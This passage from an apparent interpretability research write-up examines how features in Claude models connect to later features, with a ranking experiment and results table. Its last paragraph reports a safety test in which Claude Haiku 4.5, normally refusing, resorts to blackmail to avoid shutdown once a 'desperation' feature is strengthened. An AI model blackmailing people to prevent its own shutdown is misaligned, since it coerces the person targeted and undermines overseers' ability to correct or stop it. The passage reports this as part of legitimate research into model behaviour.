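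The two features had different effects because they feed different later features. The effective one connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for writing hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. They found these connections from virtual weights, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together, which downweights connections that the model could use but rarely does.

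To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that feature. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Information given about each feature | Average score |
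|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating text and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based only on the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding the later connections helped more than adding the promoted tokens, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more information. The improvement is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely.

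The same approach picked out one of several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that seemed to concern desperation. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. In a safety test where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, it normally refused. Strengthening the chosen feature made it resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.
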